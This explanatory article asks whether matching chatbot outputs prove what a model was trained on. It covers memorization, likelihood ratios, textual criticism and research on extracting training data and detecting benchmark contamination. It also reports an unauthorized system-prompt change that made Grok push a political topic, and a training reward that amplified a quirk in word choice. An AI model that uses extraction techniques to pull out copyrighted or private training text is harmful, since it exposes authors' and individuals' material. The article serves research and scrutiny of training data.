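# Repeated AI outputs as evidence of what a model was trained on

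## What would repeated outputs have to show about training data?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from enormous collections of text. Developers seldom publish a list of the contents, so authors, publishers and curious users have tried to infer what a model was trained on from what it writes. One kind of evidence they use is output convergence, in which the same distinctive output appears in separate conversations with one model or with several models.

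In an invented case, fifty strangers each ask one chatbot to name the heroine of a science fiction story, and all fifty get the same odd name. A novelist sees the name online and recognizes it because she made it up for a book that sold a few thousand copies. She concludes that a company trained a model on the book, which nobody had asked her permission to do.

Milder versions of this happen in practice. In *AI Names*, Voss describes asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for character names and repeatedly getting "Voss". Voss suspected that Claude had access to the user's name until a web search showed that other people were getting "Voss" too. Of 100 separate requests for a spaceship pilot's name, 40 produced the surname Voss.

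### Training, sampling and memorization

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model learns to predict the text in a huge collection. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behavior) to make the token that came next slightly more probable.

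Post-training follows pretraining and uses far less text. The developer trains the model on example answers, on preference data (pairs of answers marked better and worse) and on rewards from a scoring system. This stage shapes how the model responds, including which of many acceptable answers it tends to give. People who accuse a developer of training on a book usually mean pretraining, but a verbal habit can come from either stage. Once the developer releases the model, its weights stay fixed until the next version.

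Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives three names probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1, these become about 78%, 20% and 2% at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the top name's probability approaches 100%. A model that gave several names a substantial probability at a temperature of 1 can therefore produce fifty identical answers if the chatbot's operator set the temperature low.

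A model has memorized a training passage if it has stored the passage so that it can reproduce it word for word or nearly so. Regurgitation is when that text appears in an output. The model generates the text from its weights rather than looking it up in a file. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a sequence that occurs often enough in the training data, or in a distinctive enough form, can leave the weights so sharply tuned that choosing the most probable token at every position reproduces the original. Duplication matters most, but larger models also memorize more, and a model is more likely to continue a passage when the prompt includes more of it.

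### Four claims inside one accusation

The novelist's conclusion contains four separate claims, each of which needs the one above it and something more besides.

1. The model has a habit: it gives this name far more often than ordinary usage would lead anyone to expect, in fresh conversations that do not mention it.
2. Training caused the habit, as opposed to something that the model received along with the question.
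3. One identifiable source caused it, namely her novel.
4. The developer used that source without permission.

Fifty matching answers are very good evidence that a model has a habit, weaker evidence that training caused it, and much weaker evidence that a particular author's novel did. They are close to worthless as evidence of whether the developer had permission to use the novel, because that depends on where the training material came from and how it reached the developer. One company might license the novel from its publisher while another downloads a pirated copy. Both would train on the same words, and the weights would not record which company had a license.

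Most of the technical argument is about whether repeated outputs can be traced to one identifiable source. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) use the term "training data proof" for evidence meant to convince a third party, such as a judge, that a model was trained on certain data. How close a repeated output comes to that standard depends heavily on the kind of output.

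A long verbatim passage comes closest to showing that a model was trained on a particular text. If a writer has only two equally good options at each token, which is a very conservative assumption, a passage of 50 tokens (two to three sentences) has about a thousand trillion possible versions. A model that wasn't trained on the text would almost never produce the right one by chance. Researchers who try to recover training text use roughly this length as a rule of thumb, and Zhang and colleagues add that the passage should be hard to predict and the prompt short. Counting upward from "1 2 3 4" for 50 tokens would not be evidence, because the sequence is predictable. Even a good match doesn't show which copy of a text the model was trained on, since the same paragraph may appear on a thousand websites.

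A repeated short name or phrase is weaker evidence because it has few tokens, the genre narrows the choice further, and models favor a small set of invented names. Repeated ideas and themes are weaker still, because two writers can arrive at the same premise without sharing a sentence. Models also converge on themes. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) found a lighthouse in about half of 20,000 stories from four models, although the word is uncommon both in published novels and in the training data they could inspect.

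### Why fifty users are not fifty witnesses

When fifty strangers each report the same car leaving a burglary, their agreement is impressive because each of them looked separately. The fifty chatbot users all drew on the same weights, so their reports are not independent in this way. Whatever put the name there, the novel or something else, happened once, before any of them typed a word. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example in which a model trained without a certain text still has an even chance of behaving as though the text had been in its training data. That chance outcome is fixed during training, so everyone who later tests the finished model sees the same result.

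Answers from more users do give a more precise estimate of how often the model gives the name. Voss got it in 40 of 100 answers, which puts the true rate for that prompt between about 30% and 50%. Ten thousand requests would narrow that to within about a percentage point, but neither estimate is evidence of where the name came from.

Made-up numbers can illustrate the effect on the novelist's case. Suppose 1 in 5 models trained on her book would show the habit, and 1 in 20 models not trained on it would show it anyway, for some other reason. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of these two rates, known as the likelihood ratio, which is 0.20 divided by 0.05, or 4. Suppose also that before anyone noticed the name, a fair observer would have put the chance that this developer used this book at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. She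 has a reason to look further, but it is still more likely than not that the developer never trained on her book.

Now suppose someone treats each user's report as independent evidence and multiplies the odds by 4 for each. Five users would take the probability above 99%, and fifty would make it a practical certainty. This is a mistake because the 1 in 20 is a share of models, and all the users are talking to the same model.

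A single user supplies nearly all the evidence. Suppose a model with the habit produces the name in 30% of conversations and a model without it does so in 0.1%. If one user's request returns the name, the likelihood ratio is about 3.8. A second such result raises it to 3.999, and the other 48 can only bring it closer to the limit of 4.

The likelihood ratio can be much higher, though, if the habit is rarer among models that never had the book. If 1 in 10,000 of those models has it instead of 1 in 20, the ratio is 2,000, and the same 10% starting probability rises to more than 99%. A long passage raises the ratio this way, but a pretty name usually does not. The dispute therefore depends on how common the habit is among models without the book, which is very hard to measure. Doing so directly would mean training many copies of a commercial model without the book, which is why Zhang and colleagues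 hold that outsiders cannot estimate the risk of a false accusation for an arbitrary text.

### The older argument from shared errors

Scholars and publishers inferred copying from resemblance long before language models existed, and they learned to look for shared mistakes. Two directories can print the same correct telephone number because each asked the subscriber, but they are much less likely to print the same wrong number by coincidence.

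Textual criticism, the study of how texts changed as people copied them, rests largely on this reasoning. A standard formula for it is "community of error implies community of origin". According to Livius' *Elimination of manuscripts*, the Italian scholar Angelo Poliziano (1454–1494) was the first to see that copyists' errors could be useful. He compared manuscripts of Cicero's *Letters to Friends* and established that they all descended from one book he had seen in Vercelli, so only that book had value as evidence for what Cicero wrote. The University of Helsinki's *Eliminatio codicum descriptorum* explains that editors still set aside any manuscript that merely copies another surviving one, because it doesn't help them restore the text. Fifty transcripts from one chatbot are in much the same position, since they all come from the same weights and so are not fifty independent pieces of evidence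 about the training data.

The University of Helsinki's *Error, conjunctive* gives an example from three manuscripts of Thomas Aquinas's commentary on a work about the names of God. One manuscript has *omnia existentia*, "all existing things", which the sense requires. The other two have *divina existentia*, "divine existing things". If other errors show that neither of those two derives from the other, the shared error implies that both descend from a lost common ancestor, though it may not show what that ancestor was. For the chatbot users, the obvious common ancestor is the model itself, so the novelist can't trace the shared name back past the model without other evidence.

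Only some shared errors count as evidence. The University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant* defines a significant error as one that several copyists could not easily make independently and that a later copyist could not easily correct. Some scholars treat significance as a matter of degree and weight readings accordingly. *Divina* is arguably a middling case, since a tired scribe copying a book about divine names might write "divine" independently.

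The same weakness affects invented names that suit their genre. The journalist Max Read looked into "Elara Voss", a name that almost any language model will give to the lead character of a science fiction story. He found no real person with that name, and no character with it in any book published before 2023. Many models therefore converged on the name without copying it from a novel. A name can seem unique to its inventor even if other writers or models would arrive at it by combining the same fashionable parts.

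Publishers of reference works solved the problem by making errors on purpose. Mapmakers draw "trap streets" that do not exist, and the 1975 *New Columbia Encyclopedia* included a biography of an invented person, Lillian Virginia Mountweazel. No honest surveyor will draw the missing street, so the chance of an innocent match is close to zero. (Some researchers now plant random strings in documents for the same reason.)

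The best-known legal example is *Feist v. Rural*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1991. Rural Telephone Service, a telephone company in Kansas, had refused to license its white pages to Feist Publications, which was compiling a directory for a wider area. Feist used them anyway. Its 1983 directory had 46,878 listings, and 1,309 of them were identical to Rural's. Four of these were fictitious entries that Rural had inserted to detect copying. Feist could in principle have gathered the other 1,305 by going door to door, but the fictitious entries could only have come from Rural, so only those four were evidence of copying from one identifiable source.

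Rural still lost, because the Court held that an ordinary alphabetical list of subscribers lacks the originality that copyright requires, and that the labor of compiling it does not change this. All four claims in the novelist's accusation had true counterparts in Rural's case, yet Feist had not infringed. Copyright protects a novel far better than a telephone book, but it may not do the same for a two-word name taken from the novel.

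The older method fits language models badly because it works best when each copy has a single parent. Scribes who consulted two or more manuscripts produced what textual critics call contamination, and the German philologist Paul Maas, who gave the theory of shared errors its classic statement, warned that there was no remedy for it. A model trained on billions of documents is far more contaminated than any manuscript, so a shared error can point only to the set of documents that contain it. If only one document contains the error, the inference is strong and may even bear on where the developer got the text. For example, a misprint that exists only in one pirated scan of the novel would suggest that the developer used that scan. If reviews, forum posts and a fan wiki also contain the error, it cannot show which document the model learned it from.

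### Rival explanations

Anyone who wants to trace the novelist's name to her book has to account for at least five other ways the name could have reached the fifty users.

The repeated text may have come from the users' prompts. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a model told to repeat a random string will repeat it, and nobody would take that as evidence of training. In real cases, the prompt's role is less obvious. The users may have pasted in the same popular prompt from a forum, with a character list near the bottom, or asked for a story set in the world of the book. Only the full conversations, including any uploaded files, can rule this out.

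**Grounding or a system prompt supplied the text.** Grounding means giving a model retrieved documents while it answers, so it can output text it was never trained on. Rijo notes that the result looks identical to regurgitation of training data. In a May 2026 complaint against the AI search company Perplexity, the broadcaster CNN described a browser assistant reproducing text from a paywalled article while the same screen showed the demand to subscribe. Such copying may well be unlawful, but it doesn't require training on the article.

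A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It can make a model repeat the same subject to many unconnected users. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa with people who had asked about video games, baseball or the streaming service Max. Newsday (2025) reported xAI's explanation that an employee had made an unauthorized change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that the change was to the system prompt, which xAI then made public. Thousands of people could have confirmed the repetition, but anyone who attributed it to Grok's training data would have been wrong about the cause.

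**Many public sources contain the same information.** Zhang and colleagues imagine a developer who removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from a model's training data. The model would still be able to say who Harry Potter is, because Wikipedia, reviews, news stories and fan pages describe him. They apply the same reasoning to a lawsuit in which authors offered ChatGPT's summaries of their books as evidence that its developer, OpenAI, had trained it on them. A model could have learned to write those summaries from pages about the books. This explanation is weaker for an obscure novel, though a retailer's blurb and two reader reviews are enough to put its heroine's name on the public web.

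**Post-training created the habit.** OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT, beginning with the model GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in its metaphors. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The personality's system prompt explained part of the pattern, but the larger cause was a reward used in training to encourage the nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to conversations in which nobody had selected the personality. The reward had amplified words that the model already knew from many sources, so an author of goblin stories would have been wrong to claim that their work caused the habit.

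**The phrase came from another model's output.** Read suggests that companies probably train their models on one another's responses, which would help explain why "Elara Voss" turns up in so many of them. This is conjecture, but training on model outputs does happen within a single company. OpenAI found many example answers containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's training data, and it describes a loop in which a model's own outputs are reused as training data and strengthen the tic.

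Agreement between rival chatbots is weaker evidence than it looks, since the second may have learned the name from the first one's outputs. The second model could even give the name because of the novel when its developer never had a copy of the book. This could happen if one company trained on the novel, users posted that model's stories online, and a second company collected the stories as training data. Neither side in a dispute is likely to propose this explanation.

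## Does a model repeat itself more on text it was trained on?

To test whether repetition is a sign that a model was trained on a text, some researchers give the model the same prompt dozens or hundreds of times, measure how closely the outputs agree, and compare prompts from the training data with prompts from outside it. Models repeat themselves more on some of their training material, mostly material that appeared in the training data many times.

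### Near-identical pictures

The clearest early results came from image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a caption, until a picture remains. Each run starts from different noise, so two runs with the same caption should give visibly different pictures. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues reasoned in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) that if many runs give nearly the same picture, the model has probably memorized it.

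"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" used repeated outputs to look for memorized images in Stable Diffusion, whose 160 million training images are public. The researchers took the captions of the 350,000 images with the most near-duplicates in the training set and generated 500 pictures from each, or 175 million in all. For each caption, a program linked every pair of near-identical pictures and searched for groups in which each picture matched all the others. A group of ten or more counted as a sign of memorization, since single matching pairs gave more false alarms.

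To find near-identical pictures, the researchers cut each picture into 16 tiles and scored a pair by its worst-matching tile, because an ordinary pixel-by-pixel distance rated unrelated pictures as similar if they shared a gray background. They then compared the suspicious pictures with the training set. By a strict distance measure, 94 were near-copies of training images, and inspection by eye brought the total to 109. The top of the ranking contained 50 memorized images without a false positive. When the list was long enough to include all the memorized images, they still made up more than half of it.

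Most of the images Carlini and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-copies in the training data, though they targeted duplicated images, which exaggerates this pattern. They also recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images from Imagen, a larger private model from Google. Duplication isn't strictly necessary, because they recovered 3 of Imagen's 500 most unusual training images too, each of which appeared only once. The same search for unusual images in Stable Diffusion found nothing in 10,000 attempts. They attributed the difference to Imagen's greater size, longer training and smaller dataset.

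A generated picture can closely match a training image without being a copy of it. In an experiment with smaller models trained on a standard set of tiny photographs, nearly all the apparent copies were plain blue skies or green landscapes, even with a strict limit on the distance between a generated picture and its match. A blue sky is close to hundreds of training images, so its closeness to any one of them is weak evidence of copying. The name "Elara Voss" is weak evidence for the same reason. To correct for this in the photographs, the researchers checked whether a generated picture was much closer to one training image than to the next nearest ones. They then found 1,280 memorized images among about a million generated pictures.

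In all of this work, researchers used agreement among samples only to find candidates, which they then confirmed against the training set. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) also reports extracting images from Midjourney, a closed system. It notes that proving a picture was used in training is fairly easy for Stable Diffusion, because its training set is known, and much harder for a closed system. Later researchers have needed fewer samples. *Safer Prompts* (2025) describes 75 pictures per prompt as a compromise between 500 and the 20 to 30 that others had found reasonably representative.

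### The peakedness test

Text is a harder case, since two independent answers to the same question may share most of their words. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, designed a test for one practical worry, that the questions in a benchmark (a standard exam for models) had leaked into the training data and inflated the scores. Their test needs only the text of a model's answers. It measures peakedness, the share of repeated samples that nearly match the model's single most likely answer:

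1. Put the question to the model at temperature 0, so that it picks the most probable token at every step. The result stands in for its most likely answer.
2. Put the same question 50 more times at temperature 0.8.
3. For each of the 50 samples, find the edit distance from the first answer, which is the smallest number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other.
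4. Count the samples whose distance is at most 5% of the length of the longest answer, ignoring anything after the first 100 tokens, and divide by 50.

If the answers are 100 tokens long, a sample counts as a near-match when it differs by at most 5 tokens. Twenty near-matches out of 50 samples give a peakedness of 0.4. The default cut-off is only 0.01, so one near-match in 50 is enough to flag a question as contaminated.

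Dong and colleagues defend the idea with a calculation. If each token in the most likely answer had a 95% probability, a sample would match all 100 tokens less than 1% of the time. But the test also counts near-matches, allowing up to five edits. If the tokens varied independently, about 62% of samples would differ from the most likely answer in five places or fewer. Real samples differ more than that because one changed word affects what follows, but their calculation doesn't show that near-matches are rare without memorization.

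The experiments are better evidence that a model repeats itself more on text it was trained on. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about 7 billion parameters each, which means they trained them further on a small dataset, and included leaked programming and arithmetic questions. In one example, a single exposure increased the share of exact matches more than twentyfold, from a base of 0.35%. The test based on repetition was right in about 71% of 2,224 cases. A test based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is given the model's token probabilities, was right only about half the time.

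Peakedness compares a model's answers with one another, not with a document. This helps when the leaked solution was reworded, because the test doesn't need the exact wording. But a high score shows only that the model tends to give similar answers. Tracing those answers to a source takes a separate comparison, as it did with the pictures.

The ChatGPT results are suggestive but hard to interpret for this reason. The researchers used a stricter version of the test, which counted only exact matches and required more than 20% of samples to match. It flagged 24% of the problems in HumanEval, a public programming benchmark, for an earlier version of ChatGPT and 41% for a later one. When they rewrote and translated the problems, the rates fell to about 10% and 11%. The test flagged none of 90 problems published after the model's training data ended.

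The new problems are a weak control, because ChatGPT solved fewer than 8% of them, and a model that fails at a problem may well give varied wrong answers. The rewritten problems are a better control, although they were also harder for ChatGPT. The drop makes leakage a reasonable explanation, but it can't show whether the solutions came from the benchmark or from one of the many places programmers have posted them.

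### Training that leaves no repetition

Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, checked the peakedness test on models that Sela had deliberately contaminated. Sela fine-tuned Pythia models with 70, 160 or 410 million parameters on school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), programming problems (HumanEval) and competition mathematics (MATH). For the two sets of mathematics problems, each training set held 300 ordinary problems plus 100 planted ones, repeated 0, 1, 5 or 10 times. Sela held out another 100 problems for comparison.

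The experiments used three fine-tuning regimes. Two kept the original weights fixed and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights. The smaller adapter amounted to 0.1–0.2% of the model's parameters and the larger one to 4–6%. The third regime trained all the weights. In the main experiments, training made three passes over the data, so even a problem planted once came up three times.

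The table gives the results for the 410-million-parameter model on arithmetic. Each cell gives the accuracy of the peakedness test, followed by that of perplexity. Guessing would score 50%.

| Copies of each planted problem | Small adapter | Larger adapter | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% / 58% | 50% / 75% | 50% / 100% |
| 5 | 50% / 63% | 59% / 100% | 51% / 100% |
| 10 | 51% / 78% | 92% / 100% | 96% / 100% |

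With one copy, the peakedness test scored between 50% and 53% in every regime and on all three benchmarks. With the larger adapter it reached 92% on arithmetic, but only at ten copies, whereas perplexity reached 75% at one. Across all 27 combinations of regime, benchmark and number of copies, the peakedness test scored above 55% in 7 and perplexity in 26. The peakedness test scored this low even though Sela chose the cut-off that gave it the best results on the same problems used to evaluate it.

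In one planted problem, Martha has 18 crayons, loses half of them and buys 20 more, so she ends up with 29. The fully fine-tuned model was trained on ten copies of this problem and reproduced the training solution word for word, both at temperature 0 and in a random sample. The model with the small adapter, trained on the same ten copies, reproduced the format of the solutions, including the odd notation for arithmetic, but answered 42 at temperature 0 and 38 in the sample. Training had changed this model too, and the change was measurable in perplexity, but the model did not give the same text each time.

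The change from failure to success was abrupt. On arithmetic, training the small adapter for 20 passes through the data instead of three raised accuracy at ten copies from 51% to 92%. With only three passes, changing the temperature, number of samples or matching tolerance did not make the test work for the small adapter, and nine different random splits of the problems gave the same result.

Heavy exposure to a text did not guarantee detection either. When a model was fully fine-tuned on ten copies of competition mathematics text, the peakedness test still scored 51%, while perplexity scored 98%. Sela does not have a clear explanation for this.

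### How far the small-model results carry

Sela warns against extrapolating to larger models, but there are reasons to expect the test to do better on them. Its success seems to depend on how many weights training can change. A small adapter has about 4 million weights on a 7-billion-parameter model, but less than 1 million on the biggest model in Sela's experiments. In those experiments, the test began to work with adapters of about 25 million weights. This dependence would help to reconcile Sela's results with those of Dong and colleagues, who used 7-billion-parameter models and saw repetition after a single exposure. Larger models also memorize more in general.

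But the test may do worse on a novel, because in both studies the leaked text was used in fine-tuning, with little other material to dilute it. A novel in a pretraining collection is a tiny part of trillions of tokens, and the model may be trained on it only once.

Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) came closer to this situation in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* They compared text sampled from the training data of several open models with similar text held out from training. They measured entropy, here meaning how evenly a model spreads its probability over the most likely next tokens, rather than sampling whole answers. If training narrows a model's outputs, entropy should be lower on the text it was trained on.

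They scored the method by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training item looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen outside item, so 50% is chance. On pretraining data, the representative results for two models of about 7 billion parameters were between 47% and 53%. The AUC was 93% on one fine-tuning dataset and about 55% on two others. This is indirect evidence about the peakedness test, because next-token entropy differs from agreement among whole answers. Still, it suggests that one pass through a huge collection usually leaves too little narrowing to detect.

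Answering this question directly would require planting text in the pretraining data of a commercial-sized model. Researchers can get part of an answer from the models in *Hubble* (2025), an open collection built for research on memorization, because all of the training data is public. The largest has 8 billion parameters and was trained on up to 500 billion tokens, one-thirtieth of the 15 trillion used for Meta's Llama 3.

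### Agreement without memorization

The opposite error occurs when a task leaves little room for variety. Fu and colleagues point out that the peakedness test can give false positives on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model was never trained on a question but can work out that the answer is B, and gives B in 45 of 50 samples. Its peakedness is 0.9, far above the cut-off, but only because the model is good at the subject.

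A character's surname is nearly as constrained. *AI Names* reports that Claude named a spaceship pilot "Voss" in 40 of 100 answers. If that is Claude's most likely surname for the pilot, the peakedness is 0.4, the same as in the worked example above, where 20 of 50 samples nearly reproduced a 100-token answer. That score would be a good reason to suspect memorization of the long answer, but for the surname it only restates that the model often picks the name. The peakedness test was not designed for such short outputs, and the score means little without a comparison to other names, prompts and models.

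A low temperature makes a model's outputs agree on any prompt. Researchers can hold the temperature constant, but users of a chatbot usually don't know what temperature its operator chose.

Post-training can also make a model's answers to a question more alike, even if the question was never in its training data. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, studied a kind of post-training in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct final answers. They counted the short fragments of symbolic reasoning that recurred in at least half of a model's solutions to the same problem. Between an early and a late point in training, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 on problems used in training. On unseen problems it rose from 840 to 3,476, about 70% as much. Most of the convergence was therefore a general effect of the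 training, and only the additional increase on the training problems was evidence of which problems the developer had used.

To measure that excess, the researchers sampled 32 solutions per problem, found the distance from each to its nearest neighbor, and averaged the ten smallest distances. This method allows for several clusters of similar solutions, while the peakedness test covers only solutions near one answer. Across eight models, its average AUC was 70%, compared with 47% for the peakedness test, which is slightly worse than chance.

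Even 70% may slightly overstate how well the method works. For the four publicly released models, the unseen problems came from different collections than the training problems, so some of the difference could be due to difficulty or style. In four models with controlled training data, the AUC ranged from 57% to 80%. The method also works almost as well on paraphrased problems, which is useful for someone checking for leaked exam questions but less so for an author who needs to show that a developer used one particular wording.

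### Comparing samples with a document

An author usually wants to check a specific document, which allows a different test. The tester gives the model part of the document and checks whether any of the model's continuations resemble the rest. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, which uses only the model's text outputs.

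Researchers gave a model the first half of a passage and asked for the rest, 50 or 100 times. For each continuation they computed coverage, the share of the true second half that lies inside runs of tokens also found in the continuation. Runs must reach a minimum length, so stray matches on common words don't count. If the second half has 200 tokens and a continuation shares two long enough runs with it, one of 30 tokens and one of 10, the coverage is 20%. They then combined the scores of all the continuations, for example by taking the highest, and classified the passage as training data if the combined score was above a chosen threshold.

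Taking the highest score means the continuations don't have to agree with one another, since one very good match can be enough. More samples improved the results because they gave the model more chances to produce memorized text.

The method did well on some closed OpenAI models. On three versions of GPT-3.5, it separated famous books from books published after 2023 with an AUC between 83% and 93%. However, nobody outside OpenAI could confirm that the famous books were in the training data, and those books are also older and more often quoted than the new ones.

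A second comparison suggests how much such differences matter. GPT-4's outputs gave an AUC of 84% for telling Wikipedia articles written before 2017 from articles written after March 2024. Hallinan and colleagues then built a harder set from old and new versions of the same articles, so that the topics matched, and the AUC fell to 57%. A model can continue an article about a familiar subject more accurately than one about events after its training ended, even if it has memorized neither, which probably explains part of the 84%. But the two versions of an article also share facts and phrasing, which makes the harder task difficult even for a sound test. The results can't separate these two explanations for the drop.

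The results also don't settle whether newer models are more resistant. Hallinan and colleagues conclude that they are, and on the harder set GPT-4o's 55% was below GPT-3.5's 58–64%. But on the easier set GPT-4o reached 83%, while GPT-3.5 reached no more than 68%.

Coverage is a better test for the novelist than counting how often a name comes up, because coverage measures resemblance to her own text. She would still need comparison passages of the same age, genre and popularity that the developer certainly did not train on. Without them, a high score may mean only that the model writes well in her genre or has learned from pages that quote her.

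### Why varied answers clear nobody

If a developer defends itself by showing that its model gives fifty different answers to a prompt from the disputed book, that is very weak evidence that the model was not trained on the book. Carlini and colleagues searched for copies of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and confirmed only 109. Taking a lack of repetition as proof that an image had not been used would have been wrong for more than 99.9% of these images.

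The same caution applies to text. In Sela's experiments, a model whose training data included ten copies of a problem could still answer it differently each time. Agreement between outputs detects text that a model has memorized closely enough to reproduce despite random sampling. A model can learn a lot from a book, including its style and plot, without memorizing it that closely.

The tester can also miss text that the model memorized. Carlini and colleagues had the exact captions from the training data, but an outsider has to guess which prompt will make the model reproduce a passage. A high temperature can also hide memorization. In Sela's most favorable case for the larger adapter, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.2 lowered the accuracy of the peakedness test from 92% to 80%.

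Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a well-controlled test flags 5% of the books a developer trained on and 0.1% of the books it did not. If there was a 10% chance beforehand that the developer trained on a particular novel, a positive result raises that chance to about 85%. A negative result lowers it only to 9.6%, because the test misses 95% of the books the developer did train on.

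## Why do unconnected users get the same names, phrases and stories?

People who ask different chatbots for a story, with no further instructions, often get one about a lighthouse keeper. The evidence points mostly to what developers do to models after pretraining, although a popular book that every developer had used could also explain the repetition.

### Lighthouses in half the stories

Hamilton and Mimno sent five short requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each to four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the word "lighthouse", and seven occupations, including keeper, clockmaker and librarian. 56% of Claude's stories had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

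Of 272,600 stories that people had posted to a Reddit writing forum, fewer than 1.5% contained any of the 11 words, even though some of them, such as "baker" and "mayor", are ordinary. "Elias" is about 900 times as common in the generated stories (2,428 occurrences per million words) as in a collection of 2,700 English novels from 2007 to 2021 (2.7 per million).

The table gives the number of occurrences per million words in each model's stories and in the novels.

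| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | OLMo 3 | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 |

All four models overuse lighthouses as a setting, but they differ in the names they give characters. Elias appears mostly in Gemini's stories and Mara almost entirely in GPT-5.4 Mini's, while Claude rarely used either name. The study's abstract describes "little difference between models", which is fair for the setting but misleading about the names.

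### The search through OLMo 3's data

Of the four developers, only the Allen Institute publishes its training data, so Hamilton and Mimno searched that data for the source of the names. Pretraining did not explain why the models use the names so often. In the part of the pretraining data that a classifier labeled as fiction, "Elias" occurs 4.0 times per million words and "Elara" 1.2 times, fairly close to their rates in novels.

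Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data (3.9%) contain at least one of the 11 words. The words are more concentrated in these 78,958 stories than anywhere else the researchers looked, but far less than in the model's own output. "Elara" occurs 108 times per million words in the post-training stories and 6,626 times per million in the stories OLMo 3 writes, which is about 61 times as often. The 3,053 stories make up less than one in a million of the documents in OLMo 3's training data.

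The share of stories with at least one of the words rises from 3.0% in the example answers to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the data for training with rewards. This fits, but doesn't prove, the idea that the later stages caused most of the repetition, since they use less data but push the model harder toward certain answers. For pairs of answers, the researchers counted only the preferred one. If the rejected answers mention lighthouses just as often, preference training would not have made the model more likely to mention them.

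Hamilton and Mimno found where the words occur in one model's training data and how rare they are there. They didn't train a version of OLMo 3 without the 3,053 stories, which would show whether those stories caused the habit. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes the result as an end-to-end attribution to source documents, a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

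Hamilton and Mimno consider it likely that all current models have used preference data like OLMo 3's, but for the other three models this is an inference, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have not published their data. Shared data would explain the lighthouses well, but would not by itself explain why Claude almost never writes about Elias, Mara or Elara.

The paper also offers a guess about why lighthouses are so common in these stories. Much of the fiction in OLMo 3's post-training data features copyrighted characters or adult content. If training teaches a model to avoid both, gentle stories about lighthouse keepers may be the safest ones left. The paper leaves this for others to test.

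The search found thousands of scattered stories on many subjects, from toilet humor to fan fiction, but no single work from which OLMo 3 could have taken its habit. This is discouraging for anyone trying to trace such a habit to a stolen book, because the researchers had complete access to the data.

### How training narrows the choice

Mode collapse is the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few favored answers. One cause is human bias in preference data. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), people who compare answers tend to favor those the model was already more likely to give before post-training, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward that captures their preferences perfectly will therefore still favor conventional answers, and collecting more comparisons doesn't remove the bias.

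A mild bias toward familiar answers can produce an extreme habit. A common form of post-training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability p by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the bias adds α·log p to the reward. This multiplies the probability by an extra p^(α/β), so the final probability is proportional to p^(1 + α/β).

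A low temperature also raises probabilities to a power above 1. For example, a model might give one name a probability of 10% and ninety other names 1% each. If α is twice β, the power is 3, and the favorite's share rises from 10% to about 92%. Training has amplified a slight lean the model already had, perhaps from thousands of unrelated sources, without any new text about that name entering the training data.

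Unlike a low temperature, this change is in the weights, so users cannot easily undo it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls on prompts for which every option should have been equally likely. In some cases the favored option was more than a million times as probable as the alternative. At a temperature of 2, it would still be more than 1,000 times as probable.

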